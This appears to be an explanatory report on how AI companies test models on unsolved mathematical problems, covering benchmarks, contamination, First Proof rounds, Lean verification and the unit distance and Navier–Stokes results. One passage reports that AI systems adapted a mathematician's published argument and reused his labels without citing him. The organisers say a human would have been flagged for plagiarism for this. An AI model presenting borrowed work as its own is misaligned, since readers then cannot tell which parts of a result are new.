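# Open mathematical problems as capability tests inside AI labs, and the papers that result

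## Benchmarks, open problems and mathematical publishing

AI companies test their models throughout development, and some of those tests now use unsolved mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) describes this as a regular part of the company's work and mentions evaluating models on open research problems "during development". When a model solves such a problem, the company has both a test result and a new theorem, which it may publish.

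### How companies measure a model

Training a large language model adjusts billions of internal numbers, first to fit a huge body of text and then to do well on tasks that a program or a person can grade. This takes weeks or months. Engineers cannot tell what a model can do by inspecting those numbers, so they periodically save a copy, test it, and compare its scores with those of earlier copies and rival models. For example, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company began training a new model on August 28, 2026, saw unprecedented benchmark scores within days, and kept training the model while staff tried it on harder tasks.

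An internal model is one that a company has trained, or is still training, and has not released to the public. Companies often release these models later. OpenAI used an internal version of a model named Astra for its August results, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that the company had released GPT-6 Astra as a product by early September.

AI labs usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* describes GSM8K, a 2021 OpenAI benchmark of 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school student can solve in two to eight steps. One problem asks for the total capacity of two schools. Ali's school has a single class with room for 120 students, and John's has two classes, each an eighth that size. John's classes hold 15 students each, so the answer is 150. Scoring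 depends only on the final number, so a computer can grade the whole set quickly and without human judgment.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Just over two years after GSM8K appeared, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on it, which left later models at most eight points to gain. MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, also became saturated. The best models scored about 5% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in 2021, and OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in 2024.

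A model can also get a high score by remembering answers. Suppose a teacher's website reprints the question about the two schools with its answer, and the page ends up in the training data for a company's next model. The model can then produce 150 from memory and score as if it had done the arithmetic. Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in the training data, and it is hard to rule out when companies train on much of the public internet. Test writers can reduce the risk by keeping their material secret. For the First Proof challenge in early 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten questions that had come up in their own research, and Skuse writes that they had shared the proofs with nobody.

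### What an open problem is

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no known answer in the published literature. Sometimes someone other than the person who first asked the question has to make it precise, because a casual wording can allow several readings, some of them trivial. A problem listed as open may also have been solved already, because the literature is too large for anyone to have read all of it. On Christmas morning 2025, a student named Kevin Barreto posted an AI-generated proof for a problem that a well-known catalogue listed as open. Within hours, another user pointed out that the problem's author had settled it in a 1977 paper.

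That author was Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who lived out of a suitcase, stayed with friends, and posed questions in papers and letters until his death in 1996. He attached cash prizes to many of them, from $10 for a minor one to thousands for those he thought important or hard, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting these questions, the Erdős problems, on a website, where he also had to decide what the vaguer ones should mean. In 2026 Quanta Magazine counted 565 solved problems and 652 open ones on the site, mostly in number theory, graph theory (the study of networks) and combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging things).

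Erdős problems vary widely in importance. Some have stayed open mainly because few people tried them, and their solutions interest only a handful of specialists. One such problem is number 728, which concerns when certain numbers are divisible by others. Barreto and a friend obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model, in January 2026. The unit distance problem is far more important. Erdős posed it in 1946, and most people who work on the geometry of point arrangements have thought about it at some time.

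The problem is to find how many pairs of *n* points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n* pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the count rises only a little faster than *n* itself. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced a disproof: for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, for a fixed δ greater than 0. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The best known upper limit has been of the order of *n* to the power 4/3 since 1984, so the original question is still open even though the conjecture has been disproved. A headline that a model has "solved" a problem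 can mean either that it settled a conjecture or that it answered the original question.

The most famous open problems carry larger prizes. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that six remained when OpenAI announced its result on one of them in September 2026. That problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and forecasters use to describe moving fluids. The question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The official formulation lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them settles the prize question. A and B say in different settings that smooth flow persists, while C and D say that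 it can fail. OpenAI's proof establishes both C and D.

Another of the seven is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. In one of its many equivalent forms, it states that the number of primes below any large number stays about as close as it could to the value given by a known formula.

Some important open questions have no prize, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in theoretical computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one must decide whether some choice of true and false values meets a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The hypothesis was that every other method must also take exponentially many steps in the worst case. Computer scientists had built many further results on the assumption that it was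 true.

### What counts as a proof, and what Lean does

A proof is a chain of logical steps from definitions and established facts to the statement being proved. For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even. An even number is twice some whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b*, which equals 2(*a* + *b*), again twice a whole number. A million examples would not prove the claim, because it covers infinitely many pairs, but a single odd sum would disprove it.

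Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary prose with formulas, and they leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, because a research paper would otherwise run to thousands of pages. As a result, a mistake can go unnoticed in an omitted step that both author and reader took to be routine.

Lean, a programming language created by Leonardo de Moura, closes those gaps. The author writes the statement and the proof in full, and a small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails. In the proof about even numbers, the author would have to define "even" and justify the move from 2*a* + 2*b* to 2(*a* + *b*). Translating a statement and its proof into such a language is called formalization. It used to be slow work for people, but a shared library, Mathlib, makes it easier because everyone can reuse a fact once someone has formalized it. The Simons Foundation's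 *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants spent five eight-hour days completing the remaining steps of a formal proof of the prime number theorem, a result about a century old. The theorem needed no further confirmation, but later proofs can use the smaller results that the participants added to the library.

Lean already affects when people publish. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released three results on fluid equations but held back a fourth because its verification was not finished, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science.

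The kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the question mathematicians had in mind. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean in November 2026, the people who checked it treated these two questions separately. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had already vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis, and that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. It also reports that several proof checkers, some written in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

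A formal statement can differ slightly from the theorem in the paper. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, computer scientist Stefan Szeider examined the formal statement behind OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He found that it expresses the intended result correctly, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the main theorem in OpenAI's paper. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

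A successful check also doesn't mean that anyone understands the argument. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, and he released no conventional paper with it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

### How mathematicians normally publish

A mathematical paper usually has one author or a few, who have spent months or years on the problem. By putting their names on the paper, they promise that they can explain any line of the argument. If someone finds an error, the authors are expected to fix it or withdraw the claim.

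Mathematicians first post a paper as a preprint, a version that anyone can read for free on a public server before a journal has accepted it. They also submit it to a journal, whose editor may ask a senior mathematician for a quick opinion on whether the result is important enough. If the answer is encouraging, the editor sends the paper out for peer review, in which referees, usually anonymous, work through the proof and judge whether it is new. This can take a year or more for a long paper. Quanta Magazine quotes Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, on the unit distance paper. If a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and he had been asked for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation".

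Meanwhile the authors give talks. Seminar audiences interrupt to ask why a step works, and sometimes they find an error. Talks also bring the ideas to people who would never have opened the paper.

Authors cite the earlier work their ideas come from, including work that only partly solved the problem. Citations give credit and show readers which parts of an argument are new. A missing citation can therefore make a modest advance look like a large one, even if every step is correct.

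Priority is the recognition for being first to obtain a result. The date of the preprint usually decides it, and people who arrive independently at about the same time usually share the credit. Companies can also reach the same result independently. Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Careers and prizes depend on priority, yet mathematicians have long told one another about unfinished work, trusting that the listener will not race them to finish it. In September 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao feared that this trust was at risk. He warned that researchers may now have reason to keep promising directions to themselves, against "centuries of traditions of open science" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

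He was writing in the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed the announcement. OpenAI said it had not seen that research, and it recognized the priority of Alpöge and Buckmaster on a related problem about fluids without viscosity.

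Most of these norms are customs, and no authority can impose them on a company that posts a theorem on its own website. Some mathematicians still want companies to follow them. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American (2026) in August that OpenAI "is now fully participating in high-level research", and concluded that the usual academic standards apply to it.

### The main releases of 2026

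- May 20, the unit distance problem: OpenAI, with an internal model that was not public.
- August 1, ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science: OpenAI, with an internal version of Astra, a model that became public in September.
- September 8, the Navier–Stokes problem: OpenAI, with a newer internal model that was still in training and not public.
- October 6, a broad range of new results in mathematics: OpenAI, with an internal model that, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company was still working to release.
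- October 26, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis: OpenAI, with an internal system, as Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, reported; Anthropic released its own refutation, also from an internal model.
- November 20, the Riemann hypothesis: Alpöge, of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude; it is unclear whether the version he used was public.

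## Why companies test models on problems nobody has solved

By 2026 AI companies had nearly run out of mathematics questions with known answers that their best models could not solve. Open problems still leave models room to improve, and they have no published solution that a model could have memorised. People or computers can check a proposed answer, the work resembles real research, and outsiders can recognise a success. However, problems that almost no model can solve are about as uninformative for comparing models as problems that every model can solve.

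### How earlier tests filled up

In 2019, Google DeepMind released its Mathematics Dataset, which contained well over 100 million computer-generated questions. A bright schoolchild could answer any of them, such as a question asking for the sum of two long decimals. Some models scored about 35% straight away. According to Skuse, models saturated the dataset in 2023, when GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scored above 90%. Models had also saturated GSM8K and MATH by the end of 2024, and scores on all three are now only of historical interest.

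The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students, was a serious test of AI systems for about a year. In 2024 a combined Google system solved four of the six, but people first had to translate the questions into formal language, and three of the solutions took three days in total. In 2025 experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five within the contest's time limits, working in ordinary prose.

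Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, created a harder test called FrontierMath. It estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days. Tiers 1–3 form the base set, and Tier 4 is a smaller set of exceptionally difficult problems. Each answer is a number or a formula, so a program can grade it.

GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro later set a record with 15, or 31%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. This does not mean that Astra scores 100%, because a problem leaves the unsolved list once any model has solved it in any run, and a model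 can solve different problems in different runs. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six problems in each of two runs but eight different problems in total.

GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 50% on FrontierMath as a whole by spring 2026, and Epoch AI expected models to saturate it within a year or two. In June, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after are not directly comparable. The new version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

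Models solved a newer collection even faster, answering nearly all of its questions by the time the mathematicians who wrote them described it. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers between April 1 and May 15. Five leading models and their predecessors had one attempt each, which left 41 questions unsolved. Twenty runs by each of three models reduced that to 16, and three runs by two slower, more thorough models reduced it to 2. In September, a new generation of models left only one unsolved.

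Open problems leave models far more room to improve. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 14.0%, and the full-size open models tested scored between 5.5% and 6.7%.

### What an unsolved problem adds

A model cannot have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists this as an advantage of open problems, "at least until they are solved".

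Using open problems gives only partial protection against contamination, because the literature may contain a solution that the testers have missed, as it did for the problem whose proof Barreto posted on Christmas morning. It may also contain most of a solution. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test on 68 open Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom accept that fixed budgets and conditions do not remove this kind of contamination. Drawing on Tao, they describe a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces an argument from its training data. Towards the other, it combines known techniques in a way that can amount to legitimate research. It can be hard to judge where a particular solution lies.

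Mathematics also appeals to AI companies because a proof is either right or wrong. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* suggests that this may be a better basis for comparing models than judging how convincing their poetry is. A program can grade a FrontierMath answer by comparing it with a stored one, but an open problem has no stored answer, so a new proof needs an expert reader or a problem statement that a computer can work with. Google DeepMind's benchmark *Formal Conjectures* (2026) has 7,559 such statements, written in Lean, including 1,642 open research conjectures.

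The main reason *OEIS Open* gives for using open problems is that they are relevant to research, because they show whether AI can extend what a field knows. A contest score is weaker evidence of this ability. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) call contest questions "an artificial domain" that does not reflect how researchers do creative mathematics.

Solving a precisely stated problem is only a small part of research. Much of the work is finding the right question and building a framework for answering it. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven Millennium problems, depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's new kind of dynamics. A model given a precisely stated problem skips that work. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, describes First Proof as a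 response to companies' "growing fixation" on advanced mathematics as a benchmark, whether or not the problems matter to mathematicians.

Finally, a solved problem means something to people who have never seen the benchmark. A score of 31% on Tier 4 is hard to interpret without knowing the questions, which are mostly secret. But when OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, anyone who works on the geometry of point arrangements could judge the significance of the result. A problem's fame is a poor guide to its importance, though. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems raises this difficulty, and Epoch AI had mathematicians rate the importance of each problem in its own set before any model had solved it.

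### Why a harder test is not always a better one

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p*, and scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its average score is *p*. The variance measures how much the scores spread around that average, and is their average squared distance from it. The distance is 1 − *p* with probability *p*, and *p* with probability 1 − *p*, so the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*).

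The variance is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5. It falls to 0.0196 when *p* is 0.02 or 0.98. In both cases nearly every result is the same, so the results are little help in judging which model is better.

Suppose one model has 1.5 times another's odds of solving any given problem, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On 100 problems that the weaker model solves half the time, the expected scores are 50 and 60. On 100 that it solves 2% of the time, they are 2 and about 3, a difference that luck can easily produce. On 100 that it solves 98% of the time, they are 98 and about 98.7. A tester would need roughly ten times as many problems at the 2% level as at the 50% level to separate the two models equally reliably, and good open problems are scarce.

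Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs on Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%, which leaves no way to rank those four. Chaudhuri (2026) reports in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that an AI agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences, or about 9%. At those rates, the variance per problem is more than three times as large for the sequence conjectures as for the Erdős problems.

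Some open problems are easy enough for current models to solve. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) took 200 conjectures from recent preprints and gave them to leading GPT models in three passes. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these passed review by language models. That is about 105 of the 200, and a test separates models best when they solve about half the problems. Settling one of these conjectures is weaker evidence of ability, though, because few people have had time to try a conjecture from a recent preprint, and specialists might not find it hard.

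Companies test models on unsolved problems partly to learn whether a new model can do something that no earlier model could. Problems of middling difficulty are better for ranking models, but a rare success on a very hard problem can be strong evidence of a new ability. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is strong enough to solve a certain problem 2% of the time, and that a weaker model would solve it 0.01% of the time. One failed attempt would lower the company's estimate only to 9.8%, but one success would raise it to about 96%, because the stronger model is 200 times as likely to succeed.

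Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes recent AI results as an "existence proof", a term for an argument that shows something exists but not necessarily how common it is. A model with a 2% chance of solving each of 100 separate problems has an 87% chance of solving at least one. A company that tries enough problems should therefore expect occasional successes even from a model that nearly always fails.

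### Private questions: FrontierMath

Test writers who want to stop a model from looking up the answer can hide the question, use one whose answer they have not yet published, or use one that nobody has solved. FrontierMath's problems and solutions are private, apart from twelve public examples, so Epoch AI can give the same set to each new model and track progress over time.

The weakness of a benchmark with secret answers is that everyone else has to trust whoever can see them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. This became controversial in January 2025, shortly after OpenAI had used its FrontierMath score to promote a new model, o3. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about OpenAI's access, and critics asked whether the company could have trained on the questions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally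 agreed not to. Access matters because, as Abouzaid and colleagues note, short answers that a program can grade are also well suited to training a model.

For Tier 4, Epoch AI later gave OpenAI 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions and held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) at least once, compared with three of the 28 that OpenAI had (about 11%). The numbers are small, but there is no sign that access raised the score.

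Private answers can also be wrong, as the errors in 42% of problems showed. When the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses the point, and few outsiders can check the answer because they cannot see the question.

### Unpublished answers: First Proof

Once a problem's answer is online, it is hard to tell whether a model solved the problem or found the answer in the literature. The First Proof organisers therefore use solved but unpublished research questions. After a test they publish everything, so outsiders can examine the questions and the grading, but nobody can use those questions for such a test again.

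The organisers ran the February 2026 round as an experiment, posting ten questions with encrypted answers and releasing the answers about a week later. Anyone could take part, and nobody verified how much help a model had received. OpenAI staff entered a model that was still in training. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* page says they sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked for clearer versions of some proofs after expert feedback, and picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. OpenAI acknowledged the process was "not as clean as we would like". Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did best, solving around half the problems.

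For the June round, the organisers ran every test themselves and accepted only publicly available models, or software built on them. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers first tried candidate problems on several models, under an agreement that the providers would keep no data. They dropped two problems because the answer followed quickly from something already in the literature. Thirty expert referees then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only repairs so routine that the referee would not need to see the corrected version. Nature called the round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

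Between them, the four systems solved seven problems. The best was ProofCouncil, a harness from a team led by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. A harness is software that calls one or more models many times and has them check and revise the work. ProofCouncil's developers claim six solved problems in *ProofCouncil* (2026), while the organisers' later figures imply seven. The counts differ because some solutions fell near the pass mark.

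The systems still drew on related published work, even though the answer was unpublished. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had published a proof that a smooth Möbius band made from a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. He gave First Proof a variant to which his theorem did not directly apply, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published argument. Two of them reused his labels without citing the paper. The organisers wrote that a human who submitted such a solution would have been flagged for plagiarism.

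The time people had needed to solve a problem poorly predicted whether the systems could solve it. One system solved a problem about random processes that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and its new approach impressed the referees. But none of the systems made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth of MIT estimated had taken him about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it.

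The October round allowed longer human proofs, and the organisers deducted marks for wrong answers to give systems a reason to leave a problem blank. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists all five scores. ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven and a harness called MerLean four. Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, the only entry built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, solved none. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page shows that ProofCouncil and MerLean both used GPT-6 Astra, so part of the gap between them came from the software around the model.

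| Round | Longest human proof | Who ran the systems | Best result | OpenAI's own entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 pages | The entrants | About half | About half (internal model) |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | First Proof | 7 of 10 (ProofCouncil, about $3,200) | 5 of 10 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, $117) |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | First Proof | 9 of 10 (ProofCouncil, $1,888) | 7 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, $36) |

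The test has only ten problems, so a model that solves half of all such problems will score anywhere from three to seven in about nine rounds out of ten. The rise from five to seven for OpenAI's public model could therefore be partly luck. A larger test would be hard to organise because each round needs about thirty referees, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year.

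OpenAI and Anthropic have also given money to First Proof. The organisers say that none of it goes to the editors, and they publish the referee reports and system logs. They accept only public models, which makes the results useful to ordinary mathematicians. However, this excludes the internal models that companies most need to measure during development, so companies have to test those themselves.

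### Questions without answers

Open problems suit capability tests because a company can start at once, without commissioning secret questions or persuading outsiders that it never saw the solutions. Przemek Chojecki proposed using them this way in *Open Mathematical Problems as an AI Reasoning Benchmark*, an early 2026 paper that accompanies his collection, *UnsolvedMath*. Of the collection's 1,146 problems, 632 are Erdős problems. The rest come from sources such as David Hilbert's list of 1900, the Millennium Prize Problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems.

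Chojecki sorted the problems in the collection into five levels of difficulty. On its page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, he puts 662 problems in the lowest level, as potentially within reach of current techniques, and 136 in the highest, alongside the Millennium problems. That range could help a tester avoid a set that every model fails, although Chojecki warns that the ratings are subjective. Each entry gives the problem's statement, its background and whether it is open, but no answer and no program to check one. Grading a model's answers can therefore take weeks of expert time, even though a tester can set the questions in minutes.

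Some problems may also be impossible as posed. If a question asks for a mathematical object that does not exist, every model will fail. Testers cannot tell this failure from one caused by a model's limited ability, because nobody knows whether the object exists.

An open problem also becomes less useful as a test once someone publishes a solution, because later models can look it up. Epoch AI therefore removes solved problems from its open set and does not offer a score for comparing models. Chojecki's list includes some problems that were already solved, for historical interest, and he advises users to check each problem's status. He last updated the statuses in January 2026, and an OpenAI model has since settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the list.

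## How a test run produces a theorem

In a test run, staff give a model a set of problems and collect its answers. When the problems are open, every correct answer is a new theorem, so a theorem is a foreseeable result. It can still fairly be called a byproduct if staff mainly wanted to measure the model and would have accepted other problems of similar difficulty, but it is a goal if they picked the problem because they wanted it solved, or changed the run to make a solution more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic have described several runs in enough detail to apply this distinction, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

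### The steps of a run

A test run can begin as soon as a model in training does clearly better than its predecessors on ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI set agents to work on the Millennium problems four days after it began training the model that powered the agents.

Staff then choose the problems. In May OpenAI used a collection of Erdős problems. The ten results it published in August all concern questions where mathematicians had made no progress on the main result for at least a decade. In September the company turned to the most famous open problems. A broad collection is better for measuring a model, but solving a single famous problem is very valuable in itself.

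Staff then write the prompt. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so they have to decide which result to ask for. "Prove that no arrangement beats the grid" and "find an arrangement that beats the grid" start a model on different searches. The wording can be casual. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model.

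Staff can also add hints during the work, which makes it hard to tell how much of a proof came from the staff. OpenAI's researchers gave their model such help in the February round of First Proof and, according to The Stack, kept no clear records of the transcripts. They later said they had a technique that would give similar results without human help, but they had tried it on only one of the proofs.

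Agents do the work. Each agent is a copy of a model that repeatedly writes out some reasoning, runs a program or looks something up, and reads the result. Staff decide how many agents to assign, whether they can exchange messages, and how long they may run. Companies usually report the amount of work in output tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes. Four tokens make roughly three English words.

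Most attempts at an open problem fail, and a wrong proof can look much like a right one, so people or other agents have to pick out the answers that deserve a careful check. A tester who only wanted a score could then record the successes and failures and stop. Staff who want a theorem have a reason to continue with promising attempts by adding agents or putting partial results into new prompts. The test is then no longer a clean measurement, because later attempts run under different conditions from the first ones.

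### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. His own construction uses a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, where the point (*x*, *y*) is √(*x*² + *y*²) from the centre. Twelve grid points lie at distance 5: four like (5, 0) and eight like (3, 4). If the whole grid shrinks by a factor of 5, every point away from the edge has twelve neighbours at distance exactly 1. Each pair includes two points, so *n* points give about 6*n* pairs. Sixteen points lie at distance √65, so shrinking the original grid by a factor of √65 instead gives about 8*n* pairs.

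Improving the count further requires numbers that are the sum of two squares in many ways. These come from the Gaussian integers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. There, 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and 13 splits into (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Taking one factor from each pair gives (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*, or (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. The points (4, 7) and (8, −1) are therefore both at distance √65 from the origin. Each further prime that splits this way doubles the number of choices. But only some primes split, and each new one is larger than the last, so the distances grow quickly and the grid needs many more points to contain them. As a result, Erdős's count rises only slightly faster than *n*.

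The proof from OpenAI's model uses much larger number systems, called algebraic number fields. Two whole numbers describe a Gaussian integer, so that system has degree 2. In a suitable system of degree 100, one small prime can split into 50 pairs of factors, giving 2⁵⁰ choices, though not all are usable. The number of points also grows with the degree, but if the systems do not become too complicated, the gain grows fast enough to amount to a fixed power of *n*. Golod–Shafarevich theory, which number theorists had known for decades, shows that such systems exist.

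Earlier work had kept the number system fixed. According to *A Discovery by Accident?*, an opinion piece by vzocca, nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, and they identified the new idea as letting the degree grow without limit. In the model's written reasoning, the huge degree is described as "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

OpenAI writes that the model was general-purpose. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, given it software for searching through proof strategies, or aimed it at the unit distance problem in particular. Staff were testing whether advanced models could contribute to research, using a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. In August OpenAI again described the disproof as "discovered while evaluating an unreleased model".

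The companion paper supports part of this account. According to vzocca, it says that the model generated the proof in a single shot and that people then worked with the model to improve the exposition. That fits a test in which a model receives a problem and returns an answer. But vzocca points out that a single shot may not mean a single attempt, since OpenAI may have run the model on the problem many times. It would still be a test if every problem in the collection got many runs. If staff had tried this problem far more often than the others, it would look more as if they had singled it out.

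OpenAI verified the proof first, and only then measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing power. This suggests that the problem received special attention only after it was solved, which would make the theorem a byproduct of testing.

vzocca also argues that the discovery was an accident in a deeper sense. In this view the model recombines what it has learned without any means of telling a valid combination from an invalid one, so luck did much of the work. That was a possible reading of one isolated success in May. It is much less plausible after the results of August, September and October, because luck does not produce hundreds of proofs.

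### What the Navier–Stokes proof shows

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. The velocity at each point changes as the fluid carries its own motion along, pressure pushes on it, viscosity (internal friction) smooths out differences in velocity, and any outside force acts on it.

A much simpler equation shows how a solution can fail. Suppose a quantity *v* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *v*². Then *v* = 1/(1 − *t*) at time *t*, which increases without limit as *t* approaches 1. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or blowup. Friction can prevent it. If friction reduces the rate to *v*² − *v*, a quantity that starts at 0.5 decays toward 0, but one that starts at 2 still blows up. For a three-dimensional fluid, nobody had been able to show whether viscosity always prevents blowup.

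In OpenAI's published solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. It forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out "like spaghetti". The central region shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the energy finite. Energy is proportional to mass times the square of speed, so if the speed doubles while the volume falls to an eighth, the region's energy halves. The hard part was making the breakdown come from the fluid's own motion, since an infinite force would produce one trivially. Several terms in the equations have to grow without limit but cancel precisely enough that the remaining force stays smooth.

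OpenAI's system proved statements C and D of the prize problem, which allow an outside force on the fluid, unlike statements A and B. The proof therefore does not show that a viscous fluid can break down without such a force.

### How evaluation became a targeted attempt

On September 1 OpenAI staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI writes that the rumour and the jump in its new model's performance led staff to "evaluate it on all open Millennium Prize problems", along with several other important questions. The breadth of that list fits a test, but the rumour was a reason to want solutions soon and gave no information about what OpenAI's own model could do, so both motives were present from the first day.

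The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff divided them into groups of different sizes, and agents could communicate only within their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem, so staff did not have to guess the answer in advance. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on A and B, the statements that smooth flow persists, and others on C and D, the statements that it can fail.

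Staff also gave the system problems they considered easier, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. With no friction to smooth the flow, a blowup should be easier to produce. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the version without an outside force and found a blowup, which OpenAI says surprised its staff.

At that point the evaluation became a targeted attempt. OpenAI's staff judged that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. They put the Euler solution into the prompts, encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. When a further-trained version of the model became available,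 staff switched the agents to it.

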